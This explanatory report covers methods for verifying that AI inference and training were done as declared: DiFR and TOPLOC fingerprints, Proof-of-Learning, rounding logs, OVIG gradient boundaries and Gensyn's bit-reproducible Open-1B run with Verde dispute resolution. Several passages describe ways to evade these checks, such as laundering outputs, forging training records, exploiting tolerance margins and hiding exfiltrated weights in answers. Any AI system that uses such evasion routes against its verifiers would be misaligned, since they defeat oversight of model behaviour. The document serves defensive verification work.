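Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances. Similar activations therefore give similar fingerprints, and a large d suggests a different computation. The verifier doesn't need the sampling seed, but the prover must change its software to record the fingerprints.

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues presented earlier in 2025, uses the same idea with a different kind of compression. It takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions and encodes them as a polynomial. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes TOPLOC's records as locality-sensitive hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, allow a verifier to recognise nearly equal activations. TOPLOC applies one threshold to all models, which Karvonen and colleagues consider too coarse to detect small deviations such as compressed weights. When they trained a separate detector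 for each model, they could also detect such deviations from TOPLOC's records, but this took more data than Activation-DiFR. To detect a compressed cache on Llama 3.1 8B equally well, TOPLOC needed 0.63 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR 0.31. For a larger model that ran on an A100 while the verifier used an H200, the figures were 32 and 7.25 bytes.

Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the declared model wrote the text. A prover could take text from anywhere, run the declared model over it and send the correct fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this requires the full computation the prover was trying to avoid. Some saving remains, though, because a model reads a finished text several times faster than it writes one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the term "laundering" for having a model that needs less compute write the answer while the declared model only reads it.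 The token score should expose this, since the declared model would have drawn different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for high-stakes checks.

### How many tokens detection takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,000 chat prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. The declared configuration was vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU at temperature 1. To represent honest variation, they ran the same models on A100s, split each layer across four GPUs, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers. They also introduced deviations one at a time, including weights compressed to 4 bits, a KV cache compressed to 8 bits, a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1.

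They measured detection on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest batches of tokens. The table gives the smallest number of tokens tested at which each method reached 0.99 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Deviation | Token score | Activation fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 | Not detected |
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 4 |
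| 8-bit KV cache | 10,000 | 16 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected |

The fingerprints can't reveal a wrong seed or temperature, because neither affects the activations for a given text. The paper's abstract gives lower figures of 300 tokens and 2 tokens for the 4-bit weights, but these are based on detection averaged over all false positive rates. With at most 1 percent false positives, detection at 300 tokens is only 0.977. On the two smaller models, the token score detected the 4-bit weights and the wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens.

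Token scores need this much text because most tokens match even when the computation is wrong. On Llama, honest runs matched the verifier on 99 percent of tokens, the run with 4-bit weights matched on 92 percent, and the run with a wrong seed matched on 76 percent.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a software bug. They cite one at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. In their simulation, the program picked 1 percent of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates, with an equal chance for each. On the Qwen model, the average score did not detect the top-2 version, but a score that counted only the rarest, largest deviations detected it with 10,000 tokens.

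Averages also work poorly against a prover that cheats only occasionally. If one answer in a hundred came from a compressed model, the average score would move only a hundredth as much as if every answer did, and the verifier would need roughly 10,000 times as many tokens to detect the change. The verifier could test each answer separately instead, but a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce many false alarms. Activation fingerprints are better suited to testing individual answers, since a few tokens from each are often enough.

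### Deciding what counts as honest

Someone has to choose the range of results that a tolerance check accepts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest run with Hugging Face Transformers had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the run with 4-bit weights, excluding tokens with infinite scores. Karvonen and colleagues judged that the Transformers run differed too much to count as rounding and left it out of their main baseline for this model. An honest prover using Transformers could therefore have failed the check.

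Even the remaining honest runs varied enough to hide the change in temperature. The verifier could detect it from a few thousand tokens when it used the same GPU type, software and division of work as the prover. A verifier that knows less about the prover's system has to allow a wider margin, so it will overlook more.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each one 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and scored about half a million tokens. Groq's result was close to that of the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference. A high score shows that a provider departed from the verifier's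 specification, but the verifier must investigate further to learn why, and whether the answers are worse.

### The argument over tolerance

The main advantage of tolerance checks is that they work on the systems companies already run. The prover keeps its fast kernels and doesn't have to record its batch sizes, and the verifier can use a different type of GPU. Tolerance checks are probably sufficient for a customer who suspects that a provider has quietly compressed a model, because compression affects every answer and the evidence accumulates.

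Cankaya objects that a covert adversary will use whatever the tolerance allows. It could modify its software or add undeclared requests to a batch, and attribute the small numerical differences to rounding. Song argues more generally that any check that never rejects honest work has to accept changes no larger than rounding error. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that whoever controls a server could also hide information in ordinary-looking answers.

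Defenders of statistical checks reply that the margin is measurable, so a verifier can put an upper limit on how much information passes through it. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information that an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent, with a false positive rate below 0.01 percent. They estimate that this would slow an attacker down by a factor of more than 200. Cankaya accepts that such checks limit the hidden channel but notes that they can't close it.

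How much the remaining room matters depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. A 200-fold delay is a serious obstacle to stealing something as large as a model's weights, but much less of one to sending a short message. The limit also applies only to information in the outputs, not to how much undeclared work a prover could run alongside the declared requests, which is the main concern in an agreement between rivals. Bit-exact reruns or emulation provide stronger evidence about undeclared work, at least where the kernels' output depends on the batch size. Choosing between a tolerance and bit-exact checks is harder for training, because small differences build up from one step to the next.

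### Speculative decoding and closed models

Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model may accept a proposed token, replace a rejected one, or add an extra token when it has accepted them all. Each case uses the random numbers differently, so the verifier can't apply the ordinary score. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the prover record which case produced each token, and that the verifier then run both models over the text. Speculative decoding has many variants, and each would need its own version of this procedure. A provider with its own sampling code would also have to share that code or adopt a standard version.

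A more basic restriction is that DiFR requires the model's weights. A company can use it to check its own servers, and anyone can use it on open models, but customers of a closed model can't. Song notes that these customers also lack the seed and any hidden instructions that the company adds to their prompts. He proposes a zero-knowledge proof that accepts ordinary floating-point results if randomly chosen steps of the computation stay within set rounding limits. One such proof, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU. The tolerance in this approach is wide enough that, with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass.

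## Replaying training on different GPUs

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in one step affects all later ones, whereas a rounding difference in one chatbot answer has no effect on the next customer's answer. In a large training run, each GPU also computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the GPUs then add these gradients together, so a verifier with a different number or arrangement of GPUs would round differently.

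### How small differences grow

In its simplest form, a training step computes new weights

w′ = w − η · g(w),

where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the verifier's weights differ from the prover's by a small amount e in some direction. After both take the same step on the same data, the difference is roughly

e′ = (1 − η · h) · e + r,

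where r is the new rounding difference and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the loss curves upwards, h is positive and the old difference usually shrinks. If it curves downwards, h is negative and the difference grows. At a growth of 1 percent per step, a difference of 10⁻⁷ becomes about 21,000 times larger in 1,000 steps.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on, so a verifier should expect differences between honest runs to be largest near the start.

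### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check training despite these differences. They wanted the owner of a model to be able to prove that it had done the training, for example in a dispute over a stolen model. The prover saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings, the list of data in each batch and hashes of that data. The verifier loads a checkpoint w_t, repeats the next k steps to get its own weights w′, and accepts the segment if

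d(w′_{t+k}, w_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is the margin.

The verifier has to replay short segments because its own rounding differences would otherwise build up. Jia and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20, an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They measured the distance between the replayed and original models as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying one step at a time gave a distance of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the same starting weights and the same batches gave 0.955, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Segments of one pass through the data still gave distances well below 1, so the checkpoints developers often save anyway could be enough.

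PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error only to 0.569, and did not reduce it for the larger ResNet-50. LMSYS has since produced identical curves in two separate training runs with software that fixes the order of addition, so Jia and colleagues' conclusion that a verifier cannot reproduce an entire run no longer holds.

To save work, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a fabricated record is likely to contain a large one. The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. ResNet-20 weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps.

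The margin has to be larger than the error in an honest replay and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (cleverhans, 2021), the research group's own explanation, puts the margin at about a hundredth of that distance.

### Why a fixed margin fails

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different training data can lead to the same weights, within a small error per step. A successful replay within a margin therefore shows that the declared data could have produced the checkpoint, but not that it did. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that false records could pass the check under many different settings. The verifier needs a margin that accepts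 every honest step and rejects every false one, but nobody has a precise enough model of rounding noise in training to set it. Fang and colleagues also criticised the rule of checking the largest updates, because a prover that knows the rule can influence which segments the verifier picks. Selecting segments at random after the prover has made a commitment prevents this, but the verifier still has to set the margin.

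Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the honest error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models, replayed each step ten times and recorded the largest distance. The table shows the results for a handwritten-digit classifier that they trained and replayed on an RTX 4090 and a V100.

| Software setting | Replay on the same GPU | Replay on the other GPU |
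|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

A verifier that measured the error on its own RTX 4090 and set the margin at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest prover that used a V100. Deterministic software removed the error on the same GPU but increased it between different GPUs. Training in the BF16 number format instead of FP32 also increased the error, by a factor of up to about 1,000.

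Suliman and colleagues also found that a carefully measured margin exposes most false records of the kinds known at the time. When a false record replaced a whole batch of data, its error was at least 10,000 times an honest record's error in FP32 and at least 100 times in BF16. The gap was narrower for small changes to a batch.

Honest errors also vary from step to step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) compares gradients from a GPU with gradients computed from the same data in a protected area of a CPU. The differences are tiny in most steps, but in rare steps they can be ten times larger. A margin wide enough for the rare steps is wider than necessary for all the others. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, therefore bases its thresholds on measured differences rather than deriving a single threshold from the number format. It runs a reference program twice,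 the second time with inputs altered by about one rounding error, and measures how much the results differ.

A verifier that uses a margin therefore has to measure it for the particular model, number format, pair of GPUs and stage of training. Even then, small deviations may add up, because each replay starts from the prover's own checkpoint and the verifier allows the full margin again for every segment. The final model could be much further from an honestly trained one than any single replay shows.

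### Logging rounding decisions

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove the differences between GPUs' results instead of tolerating them. The prover computes in FP64, a 64-bit format, and rounds the result of every layer to FP32 in both the forward and backward passes. Each GPU may still add numbers in its own order, but this changes only the last digits of the FP64 result, and rounding usually removes those changes.

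Rounding fails to make the two results match when they are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the midpoint between two neighbouring FP32 numbers. Suppose 1.01 and 1.02 are neighbours, so the boundary is 1.015. The prover's GPU computes 1.01502 and the verifier's computes 1.01498. The prover rounds up to 1.02 and the verifier rounds down to 1.01, which turns a difference of 0.00004 into one of 0.01. To prevent this, the prover records "up" in a log, and the verifier reads the entry and also rounds up to 1.02.

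The verifier can't copy the prover's rounding direction for every value. If the prover computes 1.01003 and the verifier computes 1.00998, both round to 1.01, but the prover rounds down and the verifier rounds up. If the verifier copied "down", it would get 1.00 instead of 1.01. So the prover records a direction only if its result is further than a threshold τ from the rounded number, and otherwise records "ignore". With τ = 0.003, it records "up" for 1.01502, which is 0.00498 from 1.02, and "ignore" for 1.01003, which is 0.00003 from 1.01.

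The choice of τ depends on the spacing s between neighbouring numbers and the largest difference d between the two GPUs' results. The log must cover every value that could fall on opposite sides of a midpoint, and it must not give a direction for a value that could fall on opposite sides of a representable number. Both conditions hold if

d ≤ τ < s/2 − d.

A larger τ produces more "ignore" entries, and long runs of identical entries compress well. Srivastava and colleagues therefore set τ as high as they can, separately for each type of layer. They run the layer on random inputs on two types of GPU and collect the cases where the results round to different numbers. They then use a binary search to find the largest τ that would still have recorded a direction in all of those cases.

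The threshold was 0.305 times the spacing for convolutions, which add many products, 0.465 for linear layers, and 0.499, just below the midpoint, for normalization layers. If results are spread evenly between neighbouring numbers, the prover records a direction for about 39 percent of convolution outputs, 7 percent of linear outputs and 0.2 percent of normalization outputs. Because these thresholds come from tests, an unusually large difference between GPUs could still make an honest replay fail.

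### Finding the first disagreement

Once honest replays match exactly, the two parties can compare hashes instead of weights. The prover hashes its weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The verifier repeats the training using the log and builds its own tree. If the two trees have the same top hash, all the checkpoints match.

If the two parties' hashes differ, they look for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. They compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the part that contains it until they find a checkpoint that matches followed immediately by one that does not. This takes three comparisons for eight checkpoints and 20 for a million. A judge can then rerun the short stretch of training between those two checkpoints to see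 which party is wrong. A prover that refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted this search from a method for settling disputes on blockchains. The judge has to do little computation, but the verifier has to repeat the whole run to build its tree. A verifier could instead replay a random sample of segments if the prover kept the full checkpoints as well as their hashes.

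### What the logs cost

Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 50,000 small images and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on the works of Shakespeare. The prover and the verifier always ended with identical weights with the log, but their weights diverged with rounding alone.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
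|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the prover | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log entries per step that changed a result | About 25 | About 21 |

Srivastava and colleagues also had to make random numbers match across GPUs. With the same seed, PyTorch gave the same numbers on five types of GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. For longer lists, some GPUs divided the work differently and returned different numbers, so they generated long lists in pieces of at most 40,960.

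Each log entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and fit in one byte, which can hold 256 values. For GPT-2, the compressed log takes less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the training state at every step. This comparison overstates the log's advantage, because Proof-of-Learning can work with far fewer checkpoints. For ResNet-50, the log for one step is about as large as the FP32 weights, and the logs for all 100 passes through the data would take up about 7.5 terabytes.

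Almost all of this storage is wasted, since the verifier needed only about two dozen out of roughly a hundred million or more entries per step. Badash and colleagues cite the storage requirement as a drawback of such logs. Rounding to five fewer bits removed the need for corrections in both tests, but no one can guarantee in advance that it always will.

A dishonest prover could also write false directions in the log. The verifier uses a direction only to choose between the two numbers on either side of its own result, so the prover cannot insert arbitrary values. Srivastava and colleagues found that differences between GPUs changed the final weights about a hundredth as much as reordering the training data did. They leave a full analysis of manipulated logs to future work.

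These models are tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V4 has almost 14,000 times as many parameters as this GPT-2, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 1.1 million for GPT-2. The GPT-2 log takes about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 33 trillion tokens would produce 1.3 million terabytes, and a larger model would need more per token.

The extra time in the table appears to exclude the slowdown from FP64 arithmetic itself, which would be large for a developer that now trains in BF16 or FP8. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many GPUs to future work. *OPEN-1B* avoids logs by using operations that return the same bits on different processors.

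### OVIG's boundary for gradients

*OVIG* again allows results to differ within a margin, but it measures the difference in more detail. It is meant for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune an open model. As in Proof-of-Learning, the verifier replays a segment from a saved checkpoint to obtain its own final weights. It then computes one gradient at those weights and another at the prover's final weights, using the same GPU and the same batch of data for both, and compares the two gradients entry by entry.

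Comparing gradients emphasizes the weight differences that matter more for training. If the weights differ by e in a direction with curvature h, the gradients differ by about h · e. Weight differences of the same size can therefore produce much larger gradient differences in directions where the loss curves sharply than in directions where it is nearly flat.

OVIG also replaces the single distance with 23 percentiles of the differences, from the 1st to the 100th, and checks their absolute and relative sizes. Suppose honest replays differ by up to 1 in each of 100 entries, so their overall distance can reach 10. A false record that differs by 0.5 in 99 entries and by 8 in the last has a distance of about 9.4, so it would pass a limit of 10. It fails OVIG's check because its largest difference exceeds the boundary for the 100th percentile.

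To set the boundary, OVIG's developers ran the declared training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They took the largest honest difference for each entry, calculated percentiles of these differences and multiplied them by a safety factor of three. In the example, this gives a boundary of 3 for the largest difference. Honest differences were largest early in training, so a boundary set from the first steps also held for later ones.

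They tested the boundary on the language model Qwen3-4B, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the safety factor, a boundary set from the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the safety factor, a boundary set in one setting usually worked in others. In the worst case, a boundary set on mathematical training data rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments on a dataset of general instructions.

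OVIG detected every instance of four shortcuts by the prover: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, training in lower precision than declared, and changing some of the inputs. The resulting differences were typically hundreds to millions of times larger than the boundary.

In a harder test, the prover knew the boundary and made the largest manipulation that would still pass. The prover tried to change 100 predictions in which the model's leading options scored almost equally. Without any check, the prover changed 86 percent of them on Qwen3-4B. The table compares OVIG with a limit on the distance between weights, the kind of check used in Proof-of-Learning.

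| Steps per segment | Success against OVIG, both models | Against weight distance, Qwen3-4B | Against weight distance, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Benchmark scores would not have exposed the manipulation. In a separate test without a check, the prover changed all ten of its chosen predictions on each model, but overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

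Long segments also keep the method's overhead low. In a million-step run that trains 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes. A committee of five verifiers that replays 5 percent of the segments adds 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the work of setting the boundary. OVIG's developers calculate that rounding logs would take about 1,149 times as much storage.

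### What OVIG leaves unproved

OVIG's boundary is based on tests, and a substantial change in the model, software or hardware could invalidate it. The guarantee covers only deviations that change the gradient by more than the boundary allows. Where the curvature h is close to zero, the weights can differ noticeably while the gradient hardly changes. The test against a prover that knew the boundary covered one particular aim over 100 steps, so it does not show how much undetected deviations could add up over a million steps.

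Attacks on the optimizer state are also outside OVIG's scope. Many optimizers for large models keep running averages of past gradients, and these affect every later update. A verifier that checked only the weights and gradients could miss false values in those averages. OVIG's overhead figures are for plain gradient descent, which keeps no such state.

The method also depends on an honest majority in the committee and on a deposit that the prover loses if it fails a check. With 2,000 steps per segment, the million-step run has 500 segments, and the committee replays 25 of them. The committee would have a 5 percent chance of replaying a falsified segment if there were only one, and about a 40 percent chance of replaying at least one if there were ten. OVIG's developers estimate that a deposit of about $493 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable in this example. The necessary deposit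 rises with the amount the prover would gain by cheating successfully, so the verifier must be able to estimate that gain in money.

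## Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

A developer can avoid both margins and rounding logs by training with operations that return the same bits on every kind of processor. The company Gensyn did this for Open-1B, a language model it released in September 2026. According to *OPEN-1B*, 48 H100 GPUs trained the model's 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the weights, the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the training state for every step. It also supplies a program that replays a step on one ordinary computer, with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or only a CPU, and checks the result against the published hash.

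### Getting the same bits from every processor

RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, adds the terms of each sum in the same order on all hardware. It multiplies matrices as RepDL does, adding the terms of each sum one after another while the GPU works on many sums at once (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025, *Verde*).

Processors also differ in how they carry out single operations. Many can compute a × b + c with a fused instruction that rounds only once. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the processor rounds only at the end, because the exact product is 1.0201. If it rounds the product to 1.02 first, the answer is 0. Compilers choose between the two methods automatically, so Gensyn switched fusion off on every processor for Open-1B. However, Gensyn's documentation for its inference software describes RepOps as using fused instructions.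 Either method works if every machine uses it, but the two give different bits, so an auditor needs the same version of the library as the training run.

Hardware also differs in how it handles numbers very close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them. RepOps sets them to zero on all hardware, following Gensyn's general rule that more capable machines should match the least capable one.

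Random numbers also differ between makes of processor, even with the same seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The thousandth number is therefore the same no matter how many processors share the job, and a program can compute it without generating the first 999.

Open-1B does most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers, so the order of those additions doesn't affect the result. Normalization, the loss and the final layer still use floating point, so their additions need the fixed order. Training in such low precision often relies on stochastic rounding, which DeepSeek-V4 used for some gradients. Gensyn avoided stochastic rounding so that it wouldn't also have to build its position-based random numbers into the optimizer.

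### Fixing the data and the gradient sums

A replay also needs the same data in the same order. Ordinary training software gives each GPU its own share of the files and its own random numbers, so the order changes with the number of GPUs. Gensyn instead defines a single sequence of text before dividing it among the GPUs. A random number generator with the seed 42 chooses which of four public collections supplies the next document. The collections contain general web pages, educational web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical texts. Other generators, seeded with 42 and a hash of the collection's name, shuffle the files in each collection and the documents in each file. The program then joins the documents end to end and cuts them into windows of 4,097 tokens.

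In a cluster of R GPUs, GPU number r processes every window whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. GPU 5 takes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on in a cluster of 48, and would take windows 5, 29, 53 and so on in a cluster of 24. Either way, the cluster processes the same windows in each step.

Making the gradients independent of the cluster was harder. The 48 GPUs were in six servers, or nodes, of eight each. NVIDIA's usual communication library adds gradients in an order that depends on how the GPUs are arranged. Gensyn found that adding the same gradients on a single machine gave a result that differed from the library's by about one part in 10¹¹, which is enough to change the hash.

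Gensyn therefore wrote its own routines. Within a node, the GPUs first exchange their pieces of the gradient without adding anything, and each GPU then adds the pieces it has received in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7. Between nodes, the routine adds in pairs. If n₀ to n₅ are the gradients of the six nodes, the order is

((n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃)) + (n₄ + n₅).

Averages also needed a rule, because a CPU divides by 6 directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. With three significant digits, 4 ÷ 6 gives 0.667 and 4 × 0.167 gives 0.668. To get matching results, the cluster and the replay program both multiply.

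The replay can run on any supported machine, but it has to follow the original grouping of six nodes with eight GPUs each. A run on four nodes would have processed the same text but added the gradients in a different order.

### Replaying one step

For most of the run, each step covered 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. To replay such a step, one machine does the work of the 48 GPUs in turn:

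1. It loads the state before the step, which consists of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data.
2. It rebuilds the step's text windows and assigns them to 48 virtual GPUs.
3. For virtual GPU 0, it computes the gradients of six small batches of four sequences each and averages them. It repeats this for the other 47.
4. It adds up the gradients of each group of eight virtual GPUs in order, and takes the average for that node.
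5. It combines the six node averages in the same pairs as the cluster did.
6. It updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

The program keeps a running total for the current node and a few totals for the finished nodes, so it never has to store all 48 gradients. It can move the finished nodes' totals to disk.

The computation also includes training rules, such as when to skip updates. When a gradient was unusually large, Gensyn's software skipped five updates. This happened twice in the run. An auditor can reproduce these decisions because they depend only on the size of the gradient.

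On one node, the production version of the software processed about 5,300 tokens per second on each H100. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step that took the cluster 28 seconds in the main part of the run. A consumer machine would usually take longer, though Gensyn gives no times for one.

Gensyn publishes the full state only every 100 steps, so an auditor who wants to check step 150 has to start from the state after step 100 and replay 49 steps first, unless Gensyn supplies the missing state. Replaying 100 steps would take an H100 about 25 hours, or about 50 hours if the steps come from the last 40 billion tokens of the run, where each step covered twice as much text.

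Replay on a single machine also depends on the model being small. For each weight, Gensyn stores the weight itself in two bytes and two running averages in four bytes each, so each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes and all 810 or so take about 13 terabytes. With the same formats, one checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 would take 16 terabytes.

### What reproducibility cost

Gensyn compared RepOps with an optimized standard PyTorch program that trained the same model on the same data. The table shows thousands of tokens per second, excluding hashing time.

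| Nodes | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | Slowdown, 16-bit | Slowdown, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4 times | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8 times | 5.2 times |

The 16-bit column is the fairer comparison because the last column compares 8-bit RepOps with 16-bit PyTorch. The gap narrowed with more nodes partly because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the cluster's slow network. On six nodes, 8-bit RepOps reached 5.1 percent of the GPUs' theoretical peak, compared with 26.6 percent for PyTorch.

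Gensyn says reproducible training is about five times slower than standard PyTorch, but this figure leaves out hashing. With a hash after every step, as in the actual run, throughput fell to 169,400 tokens per second, which is 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The run took 27.8 days of computing, while PyTorch at its measured speed would have processed the same number of tokens in about four days.

A main-phase step took about 28 seconds with RepOps and would have taken about 4 with PyTorch. Hashing accounts for about 6 of the 24 extra seconds. Gensyn attributes this time to auditing, because the run would give the same bits without hashing. Most of that time looks avoidable, since the program copied the data from the GPUs to the CPU before hashing it, and Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs instead.

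The ordered gradient sum between nodes took 2.6 seconds. In a separate test, Gensyn's routine took 3.5 times as long as NVIDIA's on six nodes, but only 1.13 times as long on two. Adding in pairs works best when the number of nodes is a power of two, so it was poorly suited to six.

That leaves at least 15 extra seconds, mainly from the kernels. Earlier tests by Arun and colleagues help explain this extra time. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters in FP32 took 67 percent longer with RepOps than with PyTorch on an A100, and 374 percent longer on the older T4. The A100 result suggests that a fixed order of addition need not double the training time when both programs use the same slow format. The gap is much larger in 16-bit arithmetic, where PyTorch can use tensor cores. RepOps cannot simply do the same, because tensor cores round differently from one generation to the next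 and Gensyn's results must also match those of CPUs and Apple GPUs.

This part of the slowdown therefore comes from making results reproducible across different hardware. DeepSeek, which needed repeatable results only on its own hardware, reported negligible overhead for most of its kernels. But immature software probably also contributes. Integer sums can run on tensor cores because their order doesn't affect the result, yet Gensyn's 8-bit version was less than twice as fast as its 16-bit one. The 8-bit version still did some work in 16 bits, including the final layer, which holds about a sixth of the parameters, and the backward pass of attention. Gensyn has since released faster kernels for inference, but its measurements do not show how much of the 12-fold gap better training kernels could close.

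Open-1B also predicts text less accurately than a comparable 16-bit model. Gensyn trained a 16-bit PyTorch version with the same design, recipe and data order, and after 400 billion tokens Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a gap of 0.2 means that Open-1B gives the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average. For comparison, Open-1B's loss on text held back from training fell by 0.2 nats between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. The gap probably comes from the 8-bit format rather than the fixed order of addition, but Gensyn did not test the two separately over a full run.

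The slow software also limited how much data Gensyn could use. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as many tokens.

Gensyn's early attempts show that a reproducible run can still contain mistakes. In one, the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens because an 8-bit attention kernel was returning zeros for some of the gradients. A replay with the same kernel would have produced the same zeros and matched the hash.

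### Settling a dispute with Verde

If an auditor's hash differs from the developer's, the hashes alone do not show who made the error. Arun and colleagues designed Verde to settle such disputes with a referee that lacks the computing power to train the model itself. They adapted a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013 for ordinary computer programs. A customer gives the same job to two or more companies, and if their results differ, the referee looks for the first operation on which the companies disagree.

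The search begins with the training steps. Suppose both companies saved 20 checkpoints during the run. The referee compares their hashes and finds the first pair that differ. Both companies rerun the stretch leading up to that checkpoint and save 20 checkpoints within it, and so on until only one step is left. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this takes four rounds. The reruns add up to

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … ≈ 5.3 percent

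of the original work. With 100 checkpoints per round, the companies would rerun only about 1 percent, but they would need more storage. Arun and colleagues chose this method because hashing a large model after every step is slow. Gensyn accepted that cost for Open-1B, so an auditor can find the first disputed step by comparing two lists.

The referee then searches within the step. Both companies rerun it and record each operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. A record contains the type of operation, where its inputs come from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee compares the two lists of records and finds the first one that differs. What it does next depends on the difference:

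- If the companies performed different operations or connected them differently, the referee checks the customer's description of the model.
- If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. For a weight from the starting checkpoint, the honest company can prove that the value belongs to the checkpoint's Merkle tree. For the output of an earlier operation, the referee looks at that operation's record, on which both companies agreed.
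- If they used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee obtains the inputs and runs that one operation.

For example, both companies might agree on the first 411 operations and on the inputs to the 412th, a matrix multiplication, but report different results. The referee multiplies those matrices and rules against the company whose result is wrong. A large multiplication can be split into smaller ones that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

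Verde also prevents a company from changing its account during the search. The company's hash for a step is the root of a Merkle tree built from the records of all the step's operations, so any records it reveals later must match that hash. Open-1B's hashes cover the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients of each step, but not the individual operations. In a dispute about Open-1B, both sides would have to record the operations during the rerun.

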